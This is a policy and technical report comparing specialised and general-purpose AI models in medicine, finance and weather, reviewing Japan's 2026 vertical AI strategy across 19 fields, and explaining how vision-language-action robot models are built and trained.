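A common rule of thumb for the arithmetic needed in training is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the model performs about 2 operations per parameter to make its prediction (one multiplication and one addition), and about 4 more to work out how to adjust that parameter.

Suppose a shipbuilder continues to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of its own documents. That takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁹), or 4.8 × 10²⁰ operations.

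Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would be about 200,000 times as large as the shipbuilder's.

Jiang and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter version of Lang1 on 314.5 billion tokens, which by the same rule took about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations. They used 64 Nvidia H100 chips for roughly 30 days, at a cost of about $180,000. At the same cost per operation, the shipbuilder would pay around $46,000. An efficient run could cost far less, because these figures imply that the Lang1 chips ran at only about 1% of their theoretical speed.

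A medium-sized Japanese company could afford this. Finding the data would be harder, since 10 billion tokens is roughly 75,000 long books in English, and few companies have produced that much text about ships. So data is much more likely than computing power to limit vertical AI, at least for companies that start from someone else's model.

### BloombergGPT and the early medical models

The best-known early attempt at vertical AI was BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model for finance that Wu and colleagues introduced in a March 2023 paper of the same name. The financial data company Bloomberg trained it from scratch on about half financial documents, many from its own archives, and half general text. It beat general models of similar size on financial tasks.

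OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li et al., 2023) compared its results with the scores Bloomberg had published for BloombergGPT. On questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 got about 76% right and BloombergGPT 43%. GPT-4 was also better at judging whether financial news was positive or negative. BloombergGPT was slightly better at identifying the names of people, companies and places, scoring about 61% to GPT-4's 57%. On most of these tasks, GPT-4's greater general ability mattered more than Bloomberg's good data.

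Specialised models looked more promising in medicine at first. In *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024), medical models beat Meta's general-purpose LLaMA-2 on reasoning at every size tested. The best specialised system scored 90.0 at extracting disease names from text, compared with 71.3 for GPT-4.

A stricter comparison contradicted much of this. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, compared seven medical language models with the general-purpose models they were built from, so that the only difference was the medical training. They also chose the best prompt for each model, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look worse than it is. With three solved examples in the prompt, the medical version was significantly better in 12.1% of comparisons, significantly worse in 38.2%, and tied in the rest.

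*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, covered ten medical language models and added questions about real patient notes. The medical models did worse than the models they were adapted from on 56.7% of the comparisons using these notes, and better on 26.7%. When the researchers fine-tuned both versions for each task, the medical ones had an average advantage of 1.6% on textbook-style questions, but no significant advantage on patient notes. None of the developers whose models the researchers examined had tested whether their reported improvements could be due to chance.

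The study doesn't prove that medical training is useless, because most of the medical models had learned from published papers, which look very little like a doctor's hurried notes. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark in which most medical models also trailed general ones, gives the same explanation for their results and adds that many were built on outdated general models.

MedGemma is the main exception in later tests. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, it often came second, while the other medical models did no better than several general ones. In *PsychiatryBench*, it averaged 78.5%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.2%. But it scored only 81.7% on writing treatment plans, compared with 96.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

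### Two opposite results in June 2026

Two groups published tests of OpenEvidence in June 2026 and reached opposite conclusions. OpenEvidence is an American AI tool that answers doctors' questions with references to medical literature. Eric Oermann of NYU Langone and colleagues compared it, along with another clinical tool, UpToDate Expert AI, with three general-purpose models. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives their scores on 500 exam-style questions and 500 tasks from HealthBench, OpenAI's public set of health conversations:

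| System | Exam questions | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 |

Twelve clinicians also rated answers to 100 real questions from doctors, without knowing which system wrote each answer. They again preferred the general-purpose models. The clinical tools did about as well as the AI summaries in Google Search.

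*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tools' answers to 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence. In the study, 149 American doctors judged pairs of anonymous answers on topics in their own specialties. On accuracy, OpenEvidence won more comparisons than it lost, by a margin of 25 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 won about as many as they lost, and GPT-5.5 lost more than it won, by 21 points.

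Both studies have weaknesses. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that reviewers of the NYU paper thought the general-purpose models might have seen the public test questions during training. A panel of AI models also graded the answers to those questions. OpenEvidence accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest, saying they had asked to use its system to build a competing product. Oermann stands by the study and its disclosures.

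OpenEvidence recruited and paid the doctors in the Feng study. It emailed 12,000 doctors, and 149 finished the study. These doctors tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, which put GPT-5.5 at a disadvantage because its answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons.

The HealthBench results are the most revealing, because both groups used questions from it and tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenEvidence scored about 17 points below Gemini in the NYU study, but it did better than the general-purpose models when Feng's doctors compared answers side by side. The marking method may therefore matter as much as how a tool is built.

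OpenEvidence does not publish its design, so its win can't be credited to medical training in particular. Its biggest lead in the Feng study was in the quality of its sources, which suggests that retrieval accounted for much of its advantage. Neither study measured whether patients got better.

Smaller studies often favour the specialised product. In one, experts gave *GastroGPT*, a model customised for digestive diseases, 8.3 out of 10 and general-purpose models between 5.6 and 7.8. But the cases were simulated and GastroGPT's developers ran the test, so this is weaker evidence than either of the June studies.

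### Tests in Japanese

The Japanese language could give Japanese developers an advantage, because most medical models have been trained mainly on English. But the best general-purpose models already do very well on written exams. *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on questions from Japan's national licensing exams for 11 health professions, from doctors to midwives. Matsuo, who leads the government's AI panel, co-wrote the paper. On questions without images, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 95.5% and GPT-5 averaged 95.1%. The best downloadable general-purpose model reached 86.5%, and the best medical one, Lingshu 32B, reached 65.0%.

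Lingshu is much smaller than the leading models, but size explains little of the gap in scores. Gemma 4, a general-purpose model with 31 billion parameters, scored 84.4%, while MedGemma, a 27-billion-parameter medical model that Google built on the previous generation of Gemma, scored 60.6%. None of the medical models in this test was designed for Japan, so the results don't show how well a good Japanese medical model could perform.

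*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question more directly. It adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese medicine and tested 18 models, seven of which had extra training in Japanese. Doctors revised the marking criteria to fit Japan, so that a good answer would give the emergency number 119 and recommend medicines that Japanese patients can get.

For the criteria the doctors had revised, 17.7% of the verdicts differed from those under a plain translation, compared with 7.3% when the researchers simply repeated the marking. The models struggled most with Japan-specific criteria and with taking account of a patient's circumstances. Continued pretraining in Japanese and further training in reasoning both improved their answers substantially. These gains are the best evidence that Japanese developers can add something useful to a foreign model. However,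 retrieval might supply many of the same facts, such as phone numbers, without further training.

Japanese medical models may be built on foreign ones. *Generative AI and Foundation Models in Medical Image* (2026) lists Preferred-MedLLM-Qwen-72B, which Preferred Networks fine-tuned using Japan's medical licensing exam. Its base model, Qwen, comes from the Chinese company Alibaba.

### Private records and unusual images

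Lang1 is stronger evidence for specialisation than any of the exam results. Jiang and colleagues tested it on five hospital management tasks, including predicting deaths, lengths of stay and refused insurance claims. They measured how often a model ranks a patient who has the outcome, such as a return to hospital, above one who does not, so guessing would score 50%.

After fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter Lang1 averaged 85.2%. A 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with LoRA on the same tasks averaged 80.5%, and GPT-4o averaged 59.5% without fine-tuning. Predicting deaths was the only task on which a general-purpose model came close to Lang1 without fine-tuning, perhaps because published case reports describe the same warning signs.

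Training on the hospital's notes worked better than training on medical papers. With only 100 labelled examples, Lang1 beat a similar-sized model with extra training on biomedical literature by 17.9 percentage points. Lang1 also worked on records from a hospital in Boston, so what it had learned wasn't limited to one hospital.

The general-purpose models in this test are old (GPT-4o dates from 2024), and a 2026 model might do much better. *ClinicRealm* also disputes the common belief that language models do worse than locally trained systems at this kind of prediction. But a new model still can't learn from a hospital's private records unless the hospital provides them. Oermann co-wrote both this paper and the one that found OpenEvidence inferior. The two results are compatible, since his group found little benefit in buying a medical chatbot but a large benefit in training on its own records.

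Specialized models also do well on unusual images. Sellergren and colleagues tested MedGemma and Gemini 2.5 Pro on grading diabetic damage in photographs of the retina. MedGemma got 75.3% right, and the much larger Gemini got 27.7%. On microscope images of tissue, MedGemma scored 71.6% and Gemini 42.7%. Training on other images from the same collections helped MedGemma, but it also outscored Gemini, 49.9 to 37.0, on chest X-rays from a source outside its training data.

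MedGemma's advantage disappears when the images are more familiar or the task depends on words. Gemini identified skin conditions more accurately, scoring 81.0% to MedGemma's 71.7%. It also beat MedGemma on most sets of written medical questions and never trailed by more than one point. On the Japanese exam questions with images, which include photographs, charts and diagrams, MedGemma scored 34.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79.7%.

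Manufacturers rarely publish comparisons like these, partly because the test data could reveal how their plants run. A furnace's temperature logs are more like hospital records than exam questions, since they are private and linked to known outcomes. If the hospital results carry over, a steelmaker's own model has a good chance of beating a general-purpose model at predicting how the steelmaker's furnace behaves, but much less chance at explaining metallurgy.

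### Cheap and on-site use

A specialised model can be worth using even if it isn't the most accurate. Sellergren and colleagues found a 500-fold difference in computing cost between the smallest MedGemma and the most expensive model they compared it with, which would matter to a clinic that screens thousands of retinas. The developers also recommend MedGemma for users who need to work offline or need a model that doesn't change after they have checked it.

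Privacy used to be a strong argument for small medical models, because hospitals often cannot send patient data outside their own networks. That argument is weaker now that the Hokkaido hospital runs Kimi K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, entirely inside its own network on a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. Kimi scored 480 out of 500 on Japan's 2026 medical licensing exam. Staff have been able to use the system since 14 September 2026, but it is not yet connected to the electronic patient records, and Enda and colleagues have not measured whether it saves doctors time.

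A large hospital can therefore use a general-purpose model and still keep its data on its own servers. A village clinic or a machine on a factory floor can't easily house eight H200 GPUs, so small models should keep their advantage there for longer.

### A truly narrow success

Weather forecasting is one of the clearest successes for AI that is narrow in capability. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) describes GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model with only 37 million parameters. It uses the world's current weather and the weather six hours ago to predict the weather six hours ahead, then uses that prediction to calculate the next step. Forty steps give a ten-day forecast.

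Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, a weather model, from scratch on 39 years of reconstructed global weather. It beat the main forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, then the leading conventional system, on 90% of 1,380 measures. GraphCast produced a forecast in less than a minute on one chip, while the conventional forecast needed a supercomputer.

A general-purpose model could run GraphCast as a tool and explain the result, but GraphCast would still make the forecast, because a language model doesn't learn to calculate air pressure at a million grid points by reading about the weather. General-purpose models are similarly unlikely to replace AlphaFold 2 in biology. GraphCast and AlphaFold 2 both needed large, consistent scientific datasets that public institutions had spent decades building, and Japan can't create many of those by 2030.

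### How long a specialised model stays ahead

A specialised model can lose its lead quickly. When Google released MedGemma in July 2025, it was one of the best downloadable models on American medical exam questions. Less than a year later, Gemma 4, which has no medical specialisation, scored 24 points higher than MedGemma on the Japanese exams.

New general-purpose models aren't better at everything, though. In *LiveClin* (2026), a test based on clinical cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash. These were small upgrades between models that are now old, and the jump from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 is probably a better guide to what a specialised developer faces.

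A vertical AI company can protect itself by making the general-purpose model it uses easy to replace. Doctorina's developers could swap o3 for a newer model without collecting new medical data, though they would have to retest the whole product. A company that has fine-tuned a model can repeat the process on a better one if it has kept its labelled examples. Judging by the shipbuilder's $46,000, even continued pretraining seems affordable every year or two. A model trained from scratch is harder to renew because the company has to make all the improvements itself. Training from scratch can make sense for hospital predictions or weather, where general-purpose models have been weak, but it would probably waste money for a Japanese medical chatbot.

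## Which fields will the government support, and with what?

The government has chosen 19 fields for vertical AI, including manufacturing, drug discovery, elderly care and police work. It plans to support them with subsidies, shared data and laboratories, computing power and its own purchases, but its strategy doesn't set a budget for any of them.

### Where the list comes from

Furukawa's pledge is based on two documents from July 2026. One is the Cabinet Office's *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), which the cabinet adopted on 14 July. The plan puts vertical AI first because companies are already adopting it. As people use vertical AI, it collects data on how skilled workers do their jobs, which physical AI can later use. For example, a program that advises welders today could record data that a welding robot will need in a few years.

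The other document is the interim vertical AI strategy, *バーティカルＡＩ領域別戦略 中間とりまとめ* (2026), which the government presented on 10 July. It describes the problems in each field and the measures planned up to 2030. The Japan Growth Strategy Council, a government body that selects industries for investment, had already listed the same 19 fields on 10 March in a draft investment roadmap (日本成長戦略会議's *戦略17分野における「主要な製品・技術等」（先行検討分を除く）* (2026)).

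So the list was at least seven months old when Furukawa spoke in October, and his statement seems to have added no new fields, funding or deadlines.

The table follows the government's one-page summary of the strategy, with examples from the full text.

| Group | Field | Examples of what AI would do |
|---|---|---|
| Export markets | Manufacturing, including shipbuilding | Control factories, guide robots, find new materials |
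| | Logistics and transport | Plan deliveries, drive vehicles |
| | Information and communications | Predict network faults |
| | Finance | Improve customer services, handle paperwork |
| | Drug discovery | Design and test possible drugs |
| Public services | Medical care, nursing care and welfare | Write nursing notes and other records |
| | Agriculture, forestry and fisheries | Predict pests, operate fishing boats |
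| | Construction | Operate construction machines |
| | Education | Reduce teachers' paperwork, help pupils individually |
| | Public administration | Do routine office work |
| | Energy | Forecast demand, find faults in power lines |
| Strategic fields | Defence | Analyse information for commanders |
| | Police | Detect scam calls, map links between suspects |
| | Disaster prevention | Assess damage, suggest responses |
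| | Firefighting | Analyse emergency calls |
| | Cybersecurity | Find and fix software flaws |
| | Oceans | Detect unusual activity at sea |
| | Space | Detect satellite faults |
| | Scientific research | Suggest hypotheses, run experiments |

Companies in the export group already use AI to some extent. The government wants them to turn their workers' skills into data, train models on it and sell the results abroad. Public services are short of workers and have been slow to adopt AI, so the immediate aim there is to reduce workloads. In the strategic group, the main concern is dependence on foreign suppliers.

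The groups are not very consistent. The Basic Plan counts government and critical infrastructure among the areas where Japan most needs independence, yet the strategy puts public administration and energy with the public services. The case for AI in energy is also largely commercial. Japan spends more than 20 trillion yen a year on imported fossil fuels, so AI that cut that spending by 1% would save over 200 billion yen.

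Most of the products will probably be adapted general-purpose models. The Cabinet Office's AI policy office describes this as the usual method in its slides *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026). Its example is a lending tool from MUFG Bank and Sakana AI that drafts the internal proposal needed for loan approval, organises information about the borrower and simulates their finances.

### Shipbuilding

Shipyards build most ships to order, so they can't just repeat the last job. The workers who know how to adapt to each new design are getting old. To curve a thick hull plate, for example, a worker typically heats it along chosen lines with a torch, and the steel contracts as it cools. It takes years to learn where to heat the plate and for how long.

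The government wants to fund an AI system that learns from records of past work and its quality. The system would combine a ship's 3D design with sensor readings to give people or robots instructions for welding, painting or bending. To bend a hull plate, it might suggest a pattern of lines to heat. Sensors would then measure the finished curve, and the system would train on the difference between the planned and actual shape. A separate simulator would test work schedules and equipment placement before construction starts.

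The data will be hard to get because design, purchasing, construction and inspection run on separate systems, and companies use different names for the same step and different codes for the same part. The government plans to promote common names and codes and build a shared store of designs, work records, inspection results and machine data.

It also wants buyers, certification bodies and insurers to be able to consult a tamper-resistant record of what the AI decided and how the robot carried out those decisions. If a weld cracked at sea, they could use it to work out whether the shipyard, the robot maker or the software developer was responsible.

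A few leading shipyards would test the technology first, and others would follow. The strategy has no named developer, no budget and no milestone before 2030. The Cabinet Office shares responsibility for coordinating the work with the economy ministry and the transport ministry, which oversees shipbuilding. A simple milestone, such as the working hours needed per ship, would make it much easier to tell whether the project was succeeding.

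### Drug discovery

AI for drug discovery needs large numbers of consistent experimental results. Automated laboratories could produce them, but many companies can't afford to build one alone. The government therefore plans a shared laboratory. Jiji Press reported that AI and robotics companies and start-ups would be able to use it, and that the government would promote tests in which AI runs drug experiments by itself.

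In the laboratory, an AI model would propose a molecule, robots would make and test it, software would analyse the results, and the model would use them to choose the next molecule. The same equipment would also run toxicity tests and help develop manufacturing methods. Drug companies, AI developers and robot makers would lead construction, but the strategy doesn't name them.

Laboratories would also record the conditions of each experiment, such as instrument settings, in a standard format. Without this information, a model can't distinguish a poor drug from a molecule that failed because one laboratory ran the test at a different temperature.

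This plan looks more promising than the one for shipbuilding, because a shared laboratory generates its own data, while the shipbuilding plan depends on rival yards agreeing to pool their existing data. Responsibility is also clearer, since the Basic Plan assigns drug discovery AI to the health ministry alone.

The only date given before 2030 is fiscal 2027, when the government wants to start attracting foreign research institutes and organisations that support start-ups to a new centre for training and joint research. The strategy includes no budget for drug discovery or shipbuilding.

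Faster laboratory work is unlikely to bring many new medicines to pharmacies by 2030, because clinical trials usually take several years. A molecule discovered in 2028 would probably still be in trials. The government also wants AI to help write trial plans, find suitable patients and review applications for new drugs. This could save a good deal of time on paperwork, but doctors would still have to follow patients long enough to see, for example, whether a cancer came back.

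### Subsidies, data and government orders

The Basic Plan includes two subsidy programmes that help smaller companies to invest and to adopt AI. Hospitals and care providers that install AI tools would get money and advice over several years. The government would also help developers build models for manufacturing, logistics and energy, and test them with their intended users.

Some of the money would come from households and businesses through their electricity and gas bills, and will not appear in an AI budget. The government regulates what power-grid and gas-pipeline companies charge, and it plans to let them include the cost of AI systems in those charges. For the power grid, this would apply to the pricing period from 2028 to 2032.

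Computing support goes mainly to researchers. The government aims to expand the computing power shared by universities and research institutes at least tenfold by fiscal 2030. The police would get closed systems for sensitive information.

Shared data may matter more to companies. Manufacturers keep much of their basic information in daily reports and Excel files, and factories describe the same defect in different ways. The government wants to create a common layer that translates between these descriptions, so that software can match a "scratch" at one factory to a "surface fault" at another. It also plans a manufacturing centre with a database of machining and operating records, which companies could use to develop services.

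Materials companies also face the problem that their recipes are trade secrets. The government proposes to combine their data using methods that compute on hidden information, so that a model can learn from several companies' results without revealing any company's recipes to its rivals. It aims to develop new materials ten times as fast as before. But companies will join only if they trust the system and expect to gain more than they give.

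The government also plans to be a customer, placing multi-year orders for unmanned vessels and ocean monitoring. Unlike a research grant, such an order lets a start-up show a bank that it will have income after the trial ends. The government wants to use its own orders to build up Japanese developers in the strategic fields more generally. However, a developer with only one customer risks making a product that suits a ministry but that nobody else wants to buy.

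### Gennai, the government's own system

Furukawa has more direct control over Gennai than over anything else in the two documents, because his Digital Agency leads the work on it. Gennai ("GENAI" in English) is a generative AI system that the government developed in-house and is rolling out to 180,000 government employees, mostly in central ministries. It is a key part of the plans for public administration.

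All ministries are taking part in a trial of Gennai during fiscal 2026. According to the strategy, the government will use the trial to check whether Gennai is worth its cost, compare it with commercial language models, and see how much Japanese models can reduce dependence on foreign ones. It will then consider starting full use in fiscal 2027 or later. It is also making Gennai's code open-source, which should help local governments adopt AI.

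By the end of March 2027, officials should be able to build their own applications on Gennai without specialist knowledge, share them, and have AI agents run them. An official who handles building permits, for example, could make a tool that checks each permit application for missing documents. This seems a good way to capture knowledge that a software company would probably miss, although someone will have to maintain the tool when its creator changes jobs.

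The government wants to use Japanese models on Gennai, partly to support the companies that make them. This could conflict with its wish for officials to work efficiently. A slightly weaker model would probably be fine for routine letters. But if it made more mistakes in legal drafting, the extra checking could easily cost more than the government saved by avoiding foreign suppliers.

Gennai also shows how loosely the government uses the term "specialised AI". The system helps 180,000 people with all kinds of office work, and is narrow mainly in that it serves a single employer's staff.

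### How much money there is

When the government presented the strategy, Prime Minister Takaichi said that "the public and private sectors will make intensive investment" in vertical AI, according to Jiji Press. The fiscal 2026 budget gives a rough idea of how much the government could invest.

The draft budget includes 502.7 billion yen for AI, of which 115.4 billion is left after funding the SoftBank consortium's large model. If all of that went to vertical AI, each field would get an average of about 6 billion yen, or less than $40 million. The actual amount could be lower, since some of the money is presumably for other kinds of AI, or higher, since the total excludes the previous year's supplementary budget and some programmes that only partly concern AI.

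Little of this is new money for the strategy, because the government drafted the budget months before the strategy came out. The strategy also includes projects already under way, such as Gennai and the successor to the Fugaku supercomputer. The SoftBank consortium's development of a multimodal foundation model appears under both manufacturing and energy, so adding up the measures field by field would count it twice.

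The fiscal 2027 budget will be a better test of the government's support because it is the first full budget after the strategy. The cabinet usually approves a draft in late December. A separate line for shipbuilding AI or the shared drug laboratory would be a good sign, but larger totals under existing headings would be much harder to interpret.

A footnote in the Basic Plan projects public and private investment by fiscal 2040 at 23.1 trillion yen for vertical AI, 10.5 trillion for physical AI and 68 trillion, the largest figure in the plans, for the chips that physical systems need. The English translation runs the three items together, but they match the categories in the March roadmap. The footnote cites a joint meeting of two government councils on 24 June as the source of the figures.

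If the 23.1 trillion yen covers the 15 years from fiscal 2026, it averages about 1.5 trillion a year. The footnote doesn't separate public money from private. But if government spending stays at its current level, companies would have to provide most of the total, and their investment will depend on whether the products sell.

### Market and adoption targets

In its March roadmap, the Growth Strategy Council estimated Japan's vertical AI market at about 1 trillion yen in 2024 and forecast about 3 trillion in 2030, or growth of roughly 20% a year. It expected the world market to reach 33 trillion yen in 2030 and set a goal for Japan of at least 5 trillion yen in sales at home and abroad.

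This goal is very ambitious. Even if Japanese companies held the entire market in Japan, they would still need 2 trillion yen in sales abroad, or about 7% of the foreign market. If they held only half of the market in Japan, they would need 3.5 trillion yen abroad, or about 12%. Given Japan's digital deficit, either result would be a big change.

The forecast for the world market is also doubtful. A month earlier, the February slides on AI and semiconductors had put vertical AI at only 10.8 trillion yen in 2034. That also appears to be a world figure, so the two estimates probably define vertical AI differently. The 3 trillion yen forecast for Japan may depend just as much on the definition used.

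The expert panel's figures for generative AI adoption, 8.9% in medicine, care and welfare and 12.4% in logistics and transport, look low even for Japan. In a 2024 communications ministry survey, included in the Cabinet Office's July slides, 55.2% of Japanese companies used generative AI at work, compared with more than 90% in the United States, China and Germany. The surveys may count different things, but adoption among hospitals and transport companies is clearly low.

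According to Microsoft, 22.5% of people in Japan used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, up from 19.1% in the second half of 2025. Japan rose from 53rd to 48th in the world, and its growth was the third fastest.

The reasons for low use vary by field. The strategy describes hospitals with exhausted staff, little money for new systems and long-standing ties to one software supplier. Managers also can't easily tell whether an AI tool would pay for itself. Subsidies and published results could help with much of this.

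In logistics, several layers of subcontractors often arrange deliveries by phone and fax, so there is little digital information about where goods are or how long drivers wait. A subsidised AI planner would have almost no data to use until companies recorded this information.

Among Japanese people who didn't use generative AI in 2024, 40.4% said they had no need for it and 38.6% said they didn't know how to use it. A nurse is more likely to change her mind about AI if she sees a colleague use it to finish her notes half an hour early than if she receives a leaflet about it.

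The July strategy had no adoption targets for the 19 fields, though the government promised a timetable to 2030 and benchmarks to check progress. On 7 December, the AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council drew up an action plan with numerical targets for the effects of AI and digital technology in medicine, nursing and construction, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Govt to Draw Up AI, Digital Reform Principles* (2026). Targets for effects are better than targets for adoption, because a hospital could reach 100% adoption if every nurse opened a program once, but saving each nurse an hour a day would require changing how people work.

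### Are 19 fields too many?

The 19 fields cover most of the economy, with tourism, entertainment and property among the few large industries missing. Vertical AI is one of 61 products and technologies that the Growth Strategy Council has selected for priority investment. With a list this long, almost any ministry can describe its existing projects as a national priority, and a promising field may get too little money to produce anything good.

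The government says that choosing fields helps to concentrate limited money and people, and that the fields can share what they develop. Sharing makes good sense for some tools, such as software that transcribes and summarises speech. Nurses, welfare advisers, police call handlers and ambulance dispatchers all need this software, and one good product could serve them all with fairly small changes.

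Spreading the money across all 19 fields makes much less sense for specialised models, because a model trained to predict how steel bends is no use to a chemist looking for a cancer drug. The government would probably do better to help all 19 fields adopt existing AI, but spend most of the money on new models for a few fields with valuable private data and customers abroad. Materials, shipbuilding and drug discovery look like the best candidates. The government also plans specialised models for logistics, energy, telecommunications, police work and satellites, and each model will need its own data, developers and regular updates.

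## How does physical AI work, and what can robots now do?

Physical AI controls a robot with a model that has learned to choose movements from camera images, so the robot can handle objects that aren't placed precisely. The best robot models of 2026 succeed at many familiar tasks more than 90% of the time. In unfamiliar homes, or on tasks they haven't trained for, their success rate is more often between 50% and 80%, which is too low for most unsupervised work.

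### Programmed and learned movements

A conventional factory robot follows a list of positions. To program a weld, an engineer moves the arm to each point along the seam, saves the joint angles and sets the speed between points. The robot can then repeat the movement for years, usually to within a fraction of a millimetre. It needs no information about the car door it is welding, because a clamp holds every door in the same place. If a door is five centimetres too far to the left, the robot welds in the wrong spot or a sensor stops the line.

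Many factories already use a camera to find the part and software to shift the robot's programmed path to match. This works well when the part is rigid and familiar, but a crumpled towel has no standard shape for the software to look for.

A learned model replaces the list with a calculation, repeated every fraction of a second, that uses the latest images to work out where each joint should go next. If the towel moves, the images change and so do the robot's movements. But engineers can't check every movement in advance. The old method is still better for a million identical doors, while learned models make more sense for laundry, mixed groceries and other things that vary.

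### From a camera image to a motor command

Most leading robot models are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. One example is π0.7, from the American company Physical Intelligence (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026). It has about 5 billion parameters and can control several kinds of robot, mostly with two arms.

Suppose someone tells the robot to clean the kitchen. The model receives pictures from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, along with a few earlier frames that show what has just happened. It also receives the current angle of each joint.

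A vision encoder then converts the pictures into tokens, the same kind of unit a language model uses for words. The instruction becomes tokens too. The main part of the model processes all the tokens together, so it can connect the word "fridge" with the area of the picture that shows the fridge.

"Clean the kitchen" is too vague to determine a movement. A second model with the same design therefore breaks the job into smaller instructions, such as "open the fridge door". That instruction doesn't specify where to hold the door, so an image generator can also produce a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, with the gripper around the handle.

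A smaller network, the action expert, then produces 50 movement commands at a time, each giving a target position for every joint. For two six-jointed arms with grippers, that is about 700 numbers.

The action expert learns this by a method called flow matching. In training, the developers mix a recorded movement with random noise:

mixture = (1 − s) × noise + s × movement

Here s is a number between 0 and 1. The network receives the mixture and learns to predict the movement minus the noise, which is the direction from the noise to the movement. When the robot is working, the network starts with pure noise and follows its predictions for five steps to reach a usable movement.

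The random start lets the model learn different ways of doing a task without averaging them. If half the demonstrations show a mug being picked up from the left and half from the right, a model that learned the average would reach for the middle and knock the mug over. With flow matching, some starting points lead to a grasp from the left and others to a grasp from the right.

Most of the robots carry out 50 commands a second, so one batch covers a second of movement. The robot uses only the first 15 or 25 commands before it switches to a new batch based on newer pictures, so it can begin to respond in about half a second if the fridge door swings back.

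A much simpler controller turns each command into motor power. In its basic form, it uses this rule:

motor force = a × (target angle − current angle) − b × joint speed

The first term pulls the joint towards its target, like a spring. The second slows the joint so that it doesn't overshoot. Engineers choose a and b for each robot, and this part needs no AI.

Other developers also separate slow decisions from fast ones. In Figure's *Helix*, a model for humanoid robots, a vision-language model handles the overall goal while a faster network sends movement commands 200 times a second. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Generative Physical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models of this general type can control vehicles as well as humanoids.

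### Where the training data comes from

Developers of language models could use the enormous amount of text that people had already written for other reasons. Robot developers have to produce most of their data themselves, because people had no similar reason to record data such as the joint angles of a robot folding a shirt.

The most direct method is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer records the images and commands. This gives the model exactly what it has to learn, but each hour of data takes at least an hour of someone's time. The first Helix model used about 500 hours, according to Alex Knowledge Base's *Helix*, a set of online notes.

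Datasets have grown quickly since then. *XPolicyLab* (2026) cites a July 2026 paper on a model that the Chinese company Xiaomi trained on more than 100,000 hours of real robot movement. A single operator working 2,000 hours a year would need 50 years to record that much. The dataset is still small compared with those used to train language models. Someone reading aloud for 100,000 hours would read about 900 million words, less than 1% of what the small hospital model Lang1 trained on. An hour of video contains far more detail than an hour of speech, but much of that detail is repetitive, such as the same table appearing throughout.

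Video of people doing chores is cheaper. Figure, an American company that makes humanoid robots, has partnered with the property company Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 homes. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes plans to use the partnership to build a very large training set, and reports that robots learned to navigate cluttered rooms from first-person video of people. But video doesn't record how hard a person gripped a glass, and a model has to translate hand movements into gripper movements.

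Robots can also learn from their own attempts, including failed ones. Ai and colleagues used many such attempts, and labelled each recording with its speed, its quality from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot is working, they ask it for a fast, top-quality attempt with no mistakes.

The researchers tested whether labels helped robots learn to fold laundry by training models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of their recordings, and on all of them. With labels, the model kept improving as they added worse recordings. Without labels, extra data could make it worse, because the model couldn't tell a good fold from a bad one. So a factory's recordings of its robots' mistakes are worth keeping, but someone has to label them as mistakes.

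The variety of the training data also matters. Removing the 20% of data with the most varied tasks hurt π0.7's performance on new tasks much more than removing a random 20%. A company with 10,000 hours of data from one robot doing one job may therefore have less useful data than the number of hours suggests.

### Simulation and reality

The fourth source of data is simulation. A simulated robot can practise day and night without breaking anything, and a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* reports that the company trained the part of its model that handles balance and movement entirely in simulation, with more than 200,000 environments running in parallel.

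Simulators get physics slightly wrong. If the simulated friction in a cable socket is too low, the robot may learn to push too gently and fail with a real plug. Real robots also have noisy sensors, delayed commands and worn parts. *X2Real* (2026) lists these among the effects that tests on physical machines capture naturally.

Developers partly get around this by changing the friction, weights and lighting from one copy of the simulation to the next, so that the model has to learn movements that work across the whole range. If real conditions fall within that range, the movements have a good chance of working there too.

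Simulation has worked best for walking, where the robot mainly needs an accurate model of its own body and the ground. Handling objects is harder because there are so many kinds of object, and an error of a millimetre can stop a plug from going in. In *Practice Makes Precise*, Docca (2026) describes how Nvidia and its partners now use simulation for finer work such as aligning gears and connecting cables.

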